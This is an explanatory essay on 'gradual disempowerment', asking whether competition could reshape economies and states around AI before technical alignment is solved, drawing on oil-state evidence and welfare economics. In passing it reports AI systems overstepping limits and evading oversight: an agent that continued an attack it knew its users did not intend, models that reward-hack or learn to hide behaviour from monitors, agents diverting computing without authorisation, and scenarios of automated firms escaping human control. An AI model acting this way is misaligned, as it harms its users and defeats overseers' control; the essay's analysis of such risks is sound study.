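# Could AI Turn Economies and Governments Against Human Interests Before AI Systems Themselves Are Aligned?

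## The claim, its premises and its terms

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover by machines. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) uses an invented company, Hammer Co., to show how this might start. The company employs line workers, managers, a sales team and accountants. A technology firm begins to sell robots that make hammers faster than people can, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that can run the business side. The head of Hammer Co. has known the workers' families for years and would rather keep everyone on. But a rival buys the robots, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. Hammer Co. has to do the same or close, so it replaces its staff with robots and agents.

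The same thing can happen to decisions. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal right to decide, but going against the AI's advice now costs the company money.

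Competitive pressure is the threat of losing sales, security or votes by declining to do what rivals do. Some researchers expect it to affect governments and armies as well as companies, and to reshape economies and states around AI before anyone knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They fear that the reshaped institutions will stop serving people.

### Alignment, of machines and of institutions

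Technical alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) explains that they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or on written principles, and the model must generalise from a finite set of examples to situations it never met in training. The ratings only approximate what people want, and a model can learn to score well without doing what they want (reward hacking). It can also learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently in a new setting. Monitoring the model helps, but penalising it in training for what a monitor detects can teach it to hide what it is doing.

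Such failures have already happened. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called it a "misalignment incident". One of the agents had noted that the attack was outside what its users intended. It continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

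Großmann thinks that no one can solve alignment in general, partly because theorems show that no procedure can decide in every case whether a sufficiently expressive program has a given property. If "solved" meant a guarantee of that kind, alignment would never be solved, and the claim about order would be trivially true because everything would happen before then. A weaker standard is more useful. Technical alignment counts as solved when the most capable systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, at a cost that developers can afford. Worst-case theorems don't rule that out, as Großmann more or less accepts for narrow tasks.

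*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" for the degree to which any system, such as an AI model, an economy or a government, satisfies what humans want. In its example, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it and buyers earn money from their own work. Nobody designed this arrangement for coffee drinkers' benefit. Social misalignment means that an economy, state or culture no longer produces what the people living in it want.

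Every AI system in an economy could follow its owner's instructions while the economy as a whole drifted away from the interests of the people in it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less influence. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

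Research on aligning AI systems can help or hurt efforts to keep economies and governments serving human interests. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives an example of each. Making chatbots less prone to flatter their users may lower the risk of gradual disempowerment, since flattery helps to isolate people in private bubbles. Giving AI systems and their developers the ability to override certain users' commitments may raise that risk by concentrating power in the developers' hands.

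### The five premises

The argument has five parts:

1. Economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work and consent.
2. AI can end much of that dependence.
3. Competition and short time horizons push companies and states to replace people even where most would prefer otherwise.
4. People would not stop this in time, and it becomes hard to reverse.
5. All this happens before technical alignment is solved.

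Premise 1 is a claim about how things work now, and the argument depends on it more than is obvious. Kulveit and colleagues think that two forces keep institutions serving human interests. People act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and institutions also depend on them for labour, taxes, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. They suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate action, and that its importance is hard to see because no one has ever lived without it. That is plausible, but having no such case to compare with also makes the premise hard to test. The nearest comparison is with states funded mainly by oil and similar income, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Anyone who thinks that rights rest mostly on law, habit and moral conviction will reject this premise.

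Premise 2 is a forecast about technology. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. AI might compete with people across nearly all thinking work at once and, with the help of robots, across much of the rest. But the premise is only that AI *can* end the dependence; a society that could replace its judges might still choose to keep them.

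That is why the argument needs premise 3. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to explain why proposals to restrain AI development may fail. Companies that each act in their own interest, Basu argues, may end up with the worst outcome for everyone, and countries face the same problem. Short planning horizons add to the pressure. A firm that expects machines to take over a task has little reason to train people for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary.

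Premise 4 contains two claims, that resistance comes too late and that the result lasts. The second is called lock-in, where a state of affairs has become so hard to leave that it persists even when most people would prefer another. On the first, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research institute RAND describes in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) how people might not notice in time to resist. Boudreaux singles out "agenda control", in which people still make the choice but AI has already picked the options they see.

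Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios are weakest on this point because they contain feedback that strengthens the trend but none that slows it. In the scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be odd for societies with any history of conflict. This criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion. That is a reason resistance might fail, but it leaves open how hard people would fight and whether they might succeed in some countries.

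Gradual disempowerment follows from premises 1 to 4 alone. Premise 5, the one that writers in this field most often leave out, adds the timing.

### How the idea developed

The worry is older than today's AI. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who included the slow erosion of our core values by evolutionary development in a list of ways humanity could fail. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander presented the economic version in 2016 in *Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex essay about a company that makes batteries for electric cars.

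At first, the people involved with a battery company have their own purposes. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent drives a child to soccer practice in a car that runs on the company's batteries. Then algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, and robots replace the workers, with each step increasing profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would show all the usual signs of growth without serving anyone.

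Alexander also saw a problem with the story. Companies are founded to sell to people, or to other companies that sell to people, and tracing ownership back far enough should always lead to a human shareholder. A closed loop, such as a steel mine that buys only mining robots from a robot maker that buys only its steel, would have to form by accident. Alexander's other route was slippage, in which each layer of companies has slightly different goals from the layer below it, so the hundredth layer's goals could be very far from the first layer's.

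Three years later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made a more general point for a policy audience in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, analysts sorted AI's dangers into misuse, where someone does harm with the technology, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division missed a great deal, because both categories look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed adding structural risk, which is harm that arises from the way a technology changes the situation in which people compete. One can recognise a structural risk by imagining one person acting differently. The danger of misuse or accident may fall a lot if a malicious user gives up or an engineer takes more care, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than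 what set off the snow.

Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains worked as intended, but interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the war and widen it.

Competition also affects how machines are built. An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thus supply a good part of premise 3, but not premise 4, since they think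 collective agreements can relieve this kind of pressure. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a case where rival countries did this.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), Andrew Critch drew on Alexander and on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and asked what keeps such a process going. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. A walker who gets distracted will hurry to catch up, and the group will still arrive if the people at the front change places with those at the back. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one member. Critch thinks competition to produce more works the same way, and illustrates it with a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other until people can no longer stop them. If that is right, aligning or shutting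 down one AI system or company will not be enough, because another will take over its part.

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud gave the idea its current name and its fullest statement. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

- Economies, governments and other large societal systems are fairly well aligned with people at present, though nothing guarantees this.
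- Deliberate human action and the systems' reliance on human work and thought keep them aligned.
- If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken.
- Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did.
- Misalignment in one system can worsen it in others, as when an industry turns its wealth into favourable laws.
- If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe (a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, up to extinction).

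The paper examines the economy, culture and the state in turn. For each, it describes how the system works now, what AI changes, which incentives favour adopting AI, and what relative and absolute disempowerment would look like. It then discusses how the three affect one another and the remedies, which range from measuring human influence to a still undeveloped science of aligning whole societies.

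The six claims only partly overlap with the five premises. The first two claims amount to premise 1, and the fifth supports premise 4. The third is conditional on institutions coming to rely less on people. The paper argues that they will (premises 2 and 3) in its chapters, not in its list of claims. Premise 5 is not among the six claims.

A shorter version came out in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Early coverage was mostly in the specialist press, such as The Decoder's *Study warns*. By 2026 the idea had reached general news and changed slightly. CBS News kept the emphasis on competition. Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer* summarised an analysis by Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, who described something closer to a bargain, in which people gradually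 hand over control in return for wealth and convenience. In Woodhouse's *You Will Eat The Bugs*, people lose power to oligarchs rather than to a process that no one controls.

### Three readings of "precede"

Premise 5 says that the social change will precede a technical solution, which could mean any of three things:

- **It starts first.** Companies and states begin to rebuild themselves around AI before technical alignment is solved.
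- **It locks in first.** The change becomes hard to reverse before technical alignment is solved.
- **It locks in first and lasts.** The change becomes hard to reverse first, and it also hinders a technical solution or outlasts one.

"Starts first" is close to true already, since companies are handing work to systems that nobody can fully align, but it is not very alarming, because plenty of changes start early and then get corrected. "Locks in first" is a prediction about which of two uncertain dates will come first. "Locks in first and lasts" requires that prediction to be right. It also requires a reason why people with well-behaved AI systems couldn't use them to repair their institutions, or why the changed institutions would keep such systems from ever being built.

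Alexander's argument requires that the automated economy "locks in first", before alignment is solved. *Ascended Economy?* warns that automation turns the political problem of regulating companies into the scientific problem of "Friendly AI", an older name for alignment. If someone solved that problem in time, people could build ethics into the automated companies and remove much of the danger. But Alexander did not expect the economy to lock in first. The essay ends with the guess that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it.

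Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, because the drift can continue while every system follows its instructions. Their argument needs only the second half of "locks in first and lasts". A technical solution has to fail to stop the drift, but it doesn't have to come late. 80,000 Hours likewise describes a risk that remains even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming against people. Evidence that alignment will be solved early therefore would not refute this argument, but evidence that aligned AI would let people mend their institutions would badly weaken it, whether alignment or lock-in came first.

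Critch's general thesis rests on the same half, but the production web story is a less clear example of it. In the story, the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, so technical alignment has also failed. A critic could fairly say that better alignment might have saved that world. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument doesn't depend on any of the three readings, because a structural risk can arise at any date and from technology that works perfectly.

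Some authors put the handover later than premise 5 suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) places much of the competitive pressure to hand societal functions to AI during or after a period of explosive growth. Critch, in a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result, but placed this process after the development of AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability). On either timetable, developers would probably have solved, or failed to solve, the problem of aligning very capable systems by the time most of the handover took place.

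## What it means for an economy or a state to be misaligned

Kulveit and colleagues judge how aligned an economy or a state is by how far it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. An economy can therefore be partly aligned, and one can compare its alignment at two dates. Because the definition concerns results, a state full of well-meaning officials can still be badly misaligned. The results that count are those the system regularly produces, so a harvest lost to a volcano doesn't make an economy misaligned, but a famine in which merchants export grain because foreigners pay more for it does.

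### Whose wants, and which ones

"What people want" depends on which people are counted. A coffee drinker in Oslo and a coffee grower in Ethiopia belong to the same world economy but to different states, and future generations can't be consulted. Economists also have to choose whose welfare to count. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines the First Welfare Theorem, which proves that competitive markets where everything that matters has a price reach an efficient result, meaning one where nobody whose welfare is counted can gain without another losing. Perrier's model allows for AI systems whose own welfare counts, and on that assumption an economy that served only machines might be efficient. The argument about gradual disempowerment counts only people.

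People also want incompatible things. Tenants want lower rents and landlords want higher ones, and Kulveit and colleagues' definition doesn't include a way to weigh these wants against each other. Markets weigh them by money and elections weigh them by votes, and neither method is neutral. The choice of weighting matters less for the worst outcomes, because an economy in which most people couldn't feed themselves would count as misaligned under almost any weighting. It matters a lot for claims of mild drift, because people may disagree about whether a change is misalignment or good policy.

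The hardest problem is that economies and states help form the wants they are supposed to satisfy. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that people's choices mix their values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same from outside whether the reason is ambition or fear of what others think. More information about what people value is lost between the user and the market. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users, advertisers count how many people saw the ad, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system could become very good at satisfying wants that it helped create. Kulveit and colleagues' definition, taken literally, would count such an economy as fully aligned.

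It is hard to separate manipulated wants from the rest, because every want has a history. Most people learned to like coffee from other people, for example. A more workable test is whether people would still endorse a want if they knew how they acquired it. Economists have proposed several such tests, but Edelman and colleagues object that all of them depend on outside judgements, such as which conditions make a choice unreliable. Their alternative, "thick" models that record why people value something, is still mostly theoretical. Calling an economy misaligned because it manipulates people is therefore partly a moral judgement.

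### Problems that resemble misalignment

A market failure occurs when prices lead to an outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a case in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task that the owners never authorised. Diversion raises the return on the computing that still does useful work, which gives the agents a reason to switch back. But it also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. Such a loss would cut the return on production by more than it cut the agents' reward from diverting, so prices do less to discourage diversion. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central answers implied that, for now, there is a single outcome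 with fairly little diversion.

In Pinter's model, technical alignment has partly failed and the market only partly corrects for it. Social misalignment can arise without either problem. Suppose that every AI agent obeys its owner and every price is right, but most people own nothing and can't sell their work. This market is efficient in the sense that nobody could feed these people without taking something from an owner, but it doesn't give most people what they want.

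Inequality can cause misalignment, since markets respond to money, but a very unequal society may still do most of what its members want, and a perfectly equal one may give everybody the same ration of goods that nobody likes. Bad government also overlaps with misalignment, but voters can sometimes fix bad government by replacing the people in office. In a misaligned state, the new officials would face the same incentives and end up doing much the same. Misuse of AI requires someone who does harm with it, such as a fraudster who clones a voice. An example of misalignment is banks and phone companies letting that fraud continue because stopping it would cost them more.

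Writers also use similar terms with other meanings. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) uses "structural misalignment" to mean the risk that finance, infrastructure, technical capability and governance develop at different speeds or on unequal terms.

### Four test cases

The coffee supply chain in Kulveit and colleagues' example passes the test for buyers, because importers will order tea if buyers switch to it. It does less well for growers who want higher prices.

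A more awkward case, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes as a possibility, is a rich society whose members no longer steer anything. If they have what they want and don't mind their lack of control, their society counts as aligned, even though they have suffered relative disempowerment. If they do mind, the society is already failing to give them one thing they want. Even the members who don't mind are merely lucky, because they could do nothing if their wants changed or the machines began to behave differently. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) separates luck from control in a similar way. It objects to one well-known measure of power because a person who receives rewards whatever they do would score highly while steering nothing.

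Now suppose that a society knowingly votes to let AI systems make its decisions. At first it is getting what it wants, much as democracies do when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. Perrier measures the cost of delegation as the gap between what the delegate pursues and the welfare of the person it acts for. If W is that person's welfare and U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ are what a chain of delegates pursue, the last delegate's gap is

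Uₙ − W = (U₁ − W) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁)

Many small departures in the same direction therefore add up to a large one, as in Alexander's story of slippage between layers of companies, though departures in opposite directions cancel out. A vote today can't guarantee that the gap will stay small, and people born later will have had no say in it. The voters' ability to take the decisions back matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only where people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, a society that can still reverse its vote has not been permanently disempowered.

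The remaining case is a profitable industry that harms its customers. Economists usually infer that a product makes people better off if they keep using it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this inference on TikTok and Instagram, using real payments and more than 1,000 students at US colleges. Active users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, and $47 to do the same with Instagram. But they would pay an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram to have the accounts of all participating students at their university switched off, including their own. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

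The standard measure is flawed because it compares using TikTok with being the only person not using it. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. A general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result, because users of maps apps wanted those apps to exist even when the question was about everyone's use. The exact percentages call for some caution, since only 57% of students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in this stage.

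Each user gets what they want given what everyone else is doing, yet many would prefer that nobody used the product. The words "individually or collectively" matter in the definition because the industry satisfies its users' individual wants while frustrating the collective want that a large share of them hold.

### Were economies misaligned all along?

Luxury brands are another such trap. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same research, reports that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would prefer a world without any of those brands. If economies already make products that their own customers wish didn't exist, and don't need AI to do it, then perhaps "becoming misaligned" doesn't describe anything new.

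O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the present economy pursues endless growth rather than human wellbeing within environmental limits. Companies that build AI in such an economy compete for profit and speed, so their systems are unlikely to serve wellbeing either. In their view, society therefore has to align the economy first. They call this the economic alignment problem and look for answers in post-growth economics, a field that criticises rich countries for pursuing growth in gross domestic product (GDP).

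As evidence that the economy is misaligned today, O'Neill and colleagues cite humanity's crossing of seven of nine "planetary boundaries", estimated limits on safe pressure on the environment, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs. They argue that AI might add to the problem. The computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and they doubt that institutions can keep up. They expect efficiency gains to be offset by higher production, because a factory that becomes more efficient usually makes more. They also expect replaced workers to lose income to owners unless governments redistribute it.

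The paper's most original evidence concerns the meaning people find in work. In its comparison of 417 occupations, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the less satisfying ones in data from 2013. In data from 2023, this pattern weakened or even reversed, as AI began to threaten work such as teaching and therapy.

O'Neill and colleagues would therefore replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs sufficiently without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They would use the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" as a guide, a diagram whose inner ring is a minimum standard of living and whose outer ring is environmental limits. They propose taxes on environmental damage and caps on resource use, perhaps including computing. They would make AI laboratories non-profit bodies under collective ownership, or part of an international institution modelled on the physics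 laboratory CERN, and would have developers favour AI tools over autonomous agents. They prefer to offer people whose work disappears guaranteed jobs in fields such as care and environmental restoration, because they fear that a basic income alone would leave a "meaning vacuum".

The claim about growth is the weak point. Over the past two centuries, growth has often accompanied longer lives, fewer childhood deaths and less hunger, and poor countries still need more of it. O'Neill and colleagues direct their criticism at rich countries, where they argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. Economists dispute this, and some large surveys find that reported satisfaction keeps rising with income well past that point. Many voters also want growth. Growth that damages the climate may be unwise and unfair to later generations, but an economy that produces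 it isn't clearly failing to give the people living in it what they want.

O'Neill and colleagues also conclude too quickly that developing highly capable AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue growth. Developers train models on text, tasks and people's ratings, and a company that cares only about profit can still sell a model that does what its users intend. Economic incentives may well lead companies to cut corners on safety, but that is a different and more modest claim.

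Other critics apply the objection to schools, news media and governments. The share of US adults in the lowest bands of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with opinion surveys. They found that average citizens had little independent influence after accounting for the views of the wealthy and of organised interests. These critics conclude that theories of gradual disempowerment overestimate how healthy society is to begin with, and that the institutions that should notice and correct the drift may already be too weak to do so.

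We can infer little about alignment from the literacy figures alone. Gilens and Page's finding is more relevant, but average Americans still often got the policies they wanted, because richer Americans wanted them too. In those cases, as in the rich society above, people's preferences were satisfied without their steering the outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this. They argue that today's partly aligned institutions could become less aligned, because even an unfair economy now depends on most people, and AI could end that dependence. They don't claim that these institutions are just or satisfy everyone, and they also expect AI to make existing misalignments worse.

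*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports this last point with examples including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The pressure to catch fraudsters came from politics, and the algorithm made it easier to act on that pressure against many families at once.

The reply rebuts the objection that nothing new is happening, but it doesn't settle how well aligned societies are now. If the critics are right that societies are already poorly aligned, people have less alignment left to lose, but they also have weaker institutions to defend it.

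### What one could measure

There is no agreed measure of social alignment. The easiest to obtain is the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. In the US it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The labour share roughly indicates how far an economy still depends on people's work, but it leaves out their other claims on output, such as pensions, dividends and state benefits. If everyone owned shares in automated companies, the labour share could fall to zero while people still got what they wanted. It could also stay high while most of the pay went to a small group of engineers.

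Households' share of total spending would help show whom the economy produces for. In Alexander's automated economy, this share would shrink as companies bought more from one another. GDP figures would reveal only part of the change, because they count a company's purchases of machines but not of the materials it uses up in production. The share also varies for unrelated reasons. Household consumption is about two thirds of GDP in the US and around 40% in China, largely because China saves and invests more. The share also doesn't measure whether the spending does people any good. TikTok barely affects it because users mostly give the platform their attention rather than money, even though many of them would pay to be rid of it.

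A third candidate is how often people override AI systems' advice. A falling rate might mean that people have stopped thinking for themselves, or just that the advice has improved. The rate also misses Boudreaux's "agenda control", because people can't override the removal of an option they never saw. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. A patient can follow a doctor's advice without losing control of their life. Someone who rejects all of a chatbot's suggestions may still rely on it for their whole understanding of the situation.

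More formal measures also have gaps. "Empowerment", a quantity from information theory, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* accepts that it measures the person's influence rather than luck, but objects that it ignores what the person wants. Someone could score high on empowerment even if every future they could choose were bad for them.

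The most direct test would be whether outcomes change when people's wants do, for example whether governments change policy after public opinion shifts. But this test would miss cases where the system had already shaped what people want, because outcomes would still follow those wants closely.

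## Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues think two forces keep institutions serving people: explicit control, which is deliberate action such as voting or striking, and implicit control, which is institutions' dependence on people. For example, a government that impoverishes its citizens collects less tax from them.

People's deliberate influence over institutions can depend on those institutions needing them. A strike, for example, works only because the employer needs the strikers. Elections depend on clerks who count honestly and soldiers who won't keep a defeated president in office, even though an unemployed person's ballot counts as much as an engineer's. Machines that replaced those clerks and soldiers could therefore weaken the vote without any change in election law. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments rely on most people paying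 their taxes without constant coercion, and that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people.

However, being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, and the Gulf states today depend on migrant workers who have few rights. Being needed gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace and can withhold what others want from them, so Premise 1 is plausible only for people who have some freedom to refuse.

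### Armies, schools and votes

The best-known historical argument for premise 1 comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite. European rulers fought one another for centuries and needed money and soldiers. They could take some of both by force, but bargaining often took fewer resources, and the subjects who paid taxes and served in armies gained rights and services in return.

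Mass armies strengthened the subjects' position. Revolutionary France began mass conscription in 1793, and railways later let states move and supply armies of millions. Around 1900, Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all men over 21 the vote in 1918. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, traces the link between weapons and power back to the ancient world. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it. Iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population, after which power became less centralised and inequality fell.

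Scholars disagree about why governments extended the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that 19th-century elites feared revolution, and that nobody would have believed a promise of reform that left the poor without votes. Others emphasise party competition, as in 1867, when Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives gave many British urban workers the vote partly to outdo the Liberals. Military need also fits some cases badly. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war. French women worked in arms factures during the First World War but did not get the vote until 1944, and Russia conscripted millions of men in that war but gave them very little say in government.

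Schools fit the theory less well than armies do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states paid for education because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. But Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, under an absolute monarch and well before it had much industry. England did the same only in 1880, after about a century of industrialisation. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023), a study of oil states, cites research by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on another motive rulers can have for providing schools, which is to teach people to comply.

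A ruler who fears revolt depends on people's acquiescence rather than their work, and people without jobs can still riot. The historical evidence is good for the broad claim that rulers concede more to people who can hurt them. It is weaker for the claim that the need for workers was decisive, and that is the need AI threatens most directly.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" for what they think will happen when governments and companies no longer need workers. Their argument goes as follows:

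1. States, companies and other powerful organisations look after people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and people can affect who stays in power.
2. AI that can do most human work resembles oil more than it resembles the steam engine. It takes enormous capital to develop, few organisations control it, and its owners can live on the income.
3. States will then get their revenue by taxing AI companies and other businesses, and companies will get theirs from AI systems. Spending on schools, salaries and welfare will bring no return.
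4. Powerful organisations will therefore cut that spending.
5. People without an income will find it hard to press their demands, so the political reason for looking after them will weaken too.

Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do badly. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has to prepare for when the oil runs out. They also argue that customers' preference for humans won't be enough to keep some jobs safe, because parents may still want human teachers, but somebody has to fund the school.

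A numerical example illustrates the third step. Suppose that schooling a child costs the state 100 and raises the child's later wages by a total of 500, both in today's money. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back 0.3 × 500 = 150, a profit of 50. If AI cuts the wage gain to 200, the state gets back only 0.3 × 200 = 60, a loss of 40.

The school is still worth building at that point, because it costs 100 and raises the pupil's wages by 200, of which the pupil keeps 140. At a 30% tax rate, the government recovers its spending only if the wage gain is at least about 333 (100 divided by 0.3), but the school is worth more than it costs whenever the gain is above 100. If the gain is between 100 and 333, a government would pay for the school if it wanted its people to be better off, but not if it wanted only revenue.

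Even below 100, a state has reasons to pay for schools. Parents vote, and they need somewhere safe for their children during the day. Many people think children have a right to an education whatever they go on to earn. A ruler who wants obedient subjects may also want schools. A state that taxed a booming AI industry might also be able to afford a loss of 40 more easily than governments can now. The fourth step therefore doesn't follow from the third alone. In a democracy, it also requires voters to have lost much of their influence, and the fifth step can't explain that loss because it assumes the cuts have already happened.

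### What oil states do for their people

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, since their governments can raise money without taxing people's work. Drago and Laine begin with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The country is a poor example because untapped minerals bring a government no income, and because the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, blames a long history of conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

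Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea is much more informative. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

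Oman's history suggests why. After the discovery of oil in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said refused to spend much of the revenue on the population. The 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Said told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." But a Marxist rebellion was growing in the south, and a second movement began to organise elsewhere. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos took power with British help. Both Qaboos and the British believed that only development would prevent a revolution. The country had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Military spending grew too, because there was enough oil money for both.

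Eibl and Hertog then tested this explanation on countries around the world. They compared each country that faced a serious movement against its regime with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path beforehand. Oil states whose rulers faced a movement to take over the central government later had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher than oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. The study covers few cases, and the result holds only for left-wing movements. Eibl and Hertog also couldn't test whether unthreatened oil states do less for their people than states without oil.

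Oman's rulers didn't need their subjects' taxes but served their subjects anyway because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this fear. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect people, they could return to repression after making concessions, and AI would give them far better surveillance and weapons. The evidence is against the second reason. Oman's rebels had lost by 1976, yet the government kept funding generous services for decades, perhaps because withdrawing them would have given people something to rally against. The third reason is more serious, because rulers who could prevent a revolt would no longer have to serve people to avoid one.

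*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil and says that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". That is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both countries are evidence against the claim it is used to support, that a state which doesn't need its citizens' work will leave them destitute.

Norway did better still. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine propose that one warning sign of the intelligence curse is governments' revenue starting to look like that of Norway (about 30% from oil), Saudi Arabia (75%) or Congo (about a third from mining). But Norway and Congo treat their people very differently, even though they get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent and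 fairly honest civil service when it found oil.

### Whether oil weakens democracy

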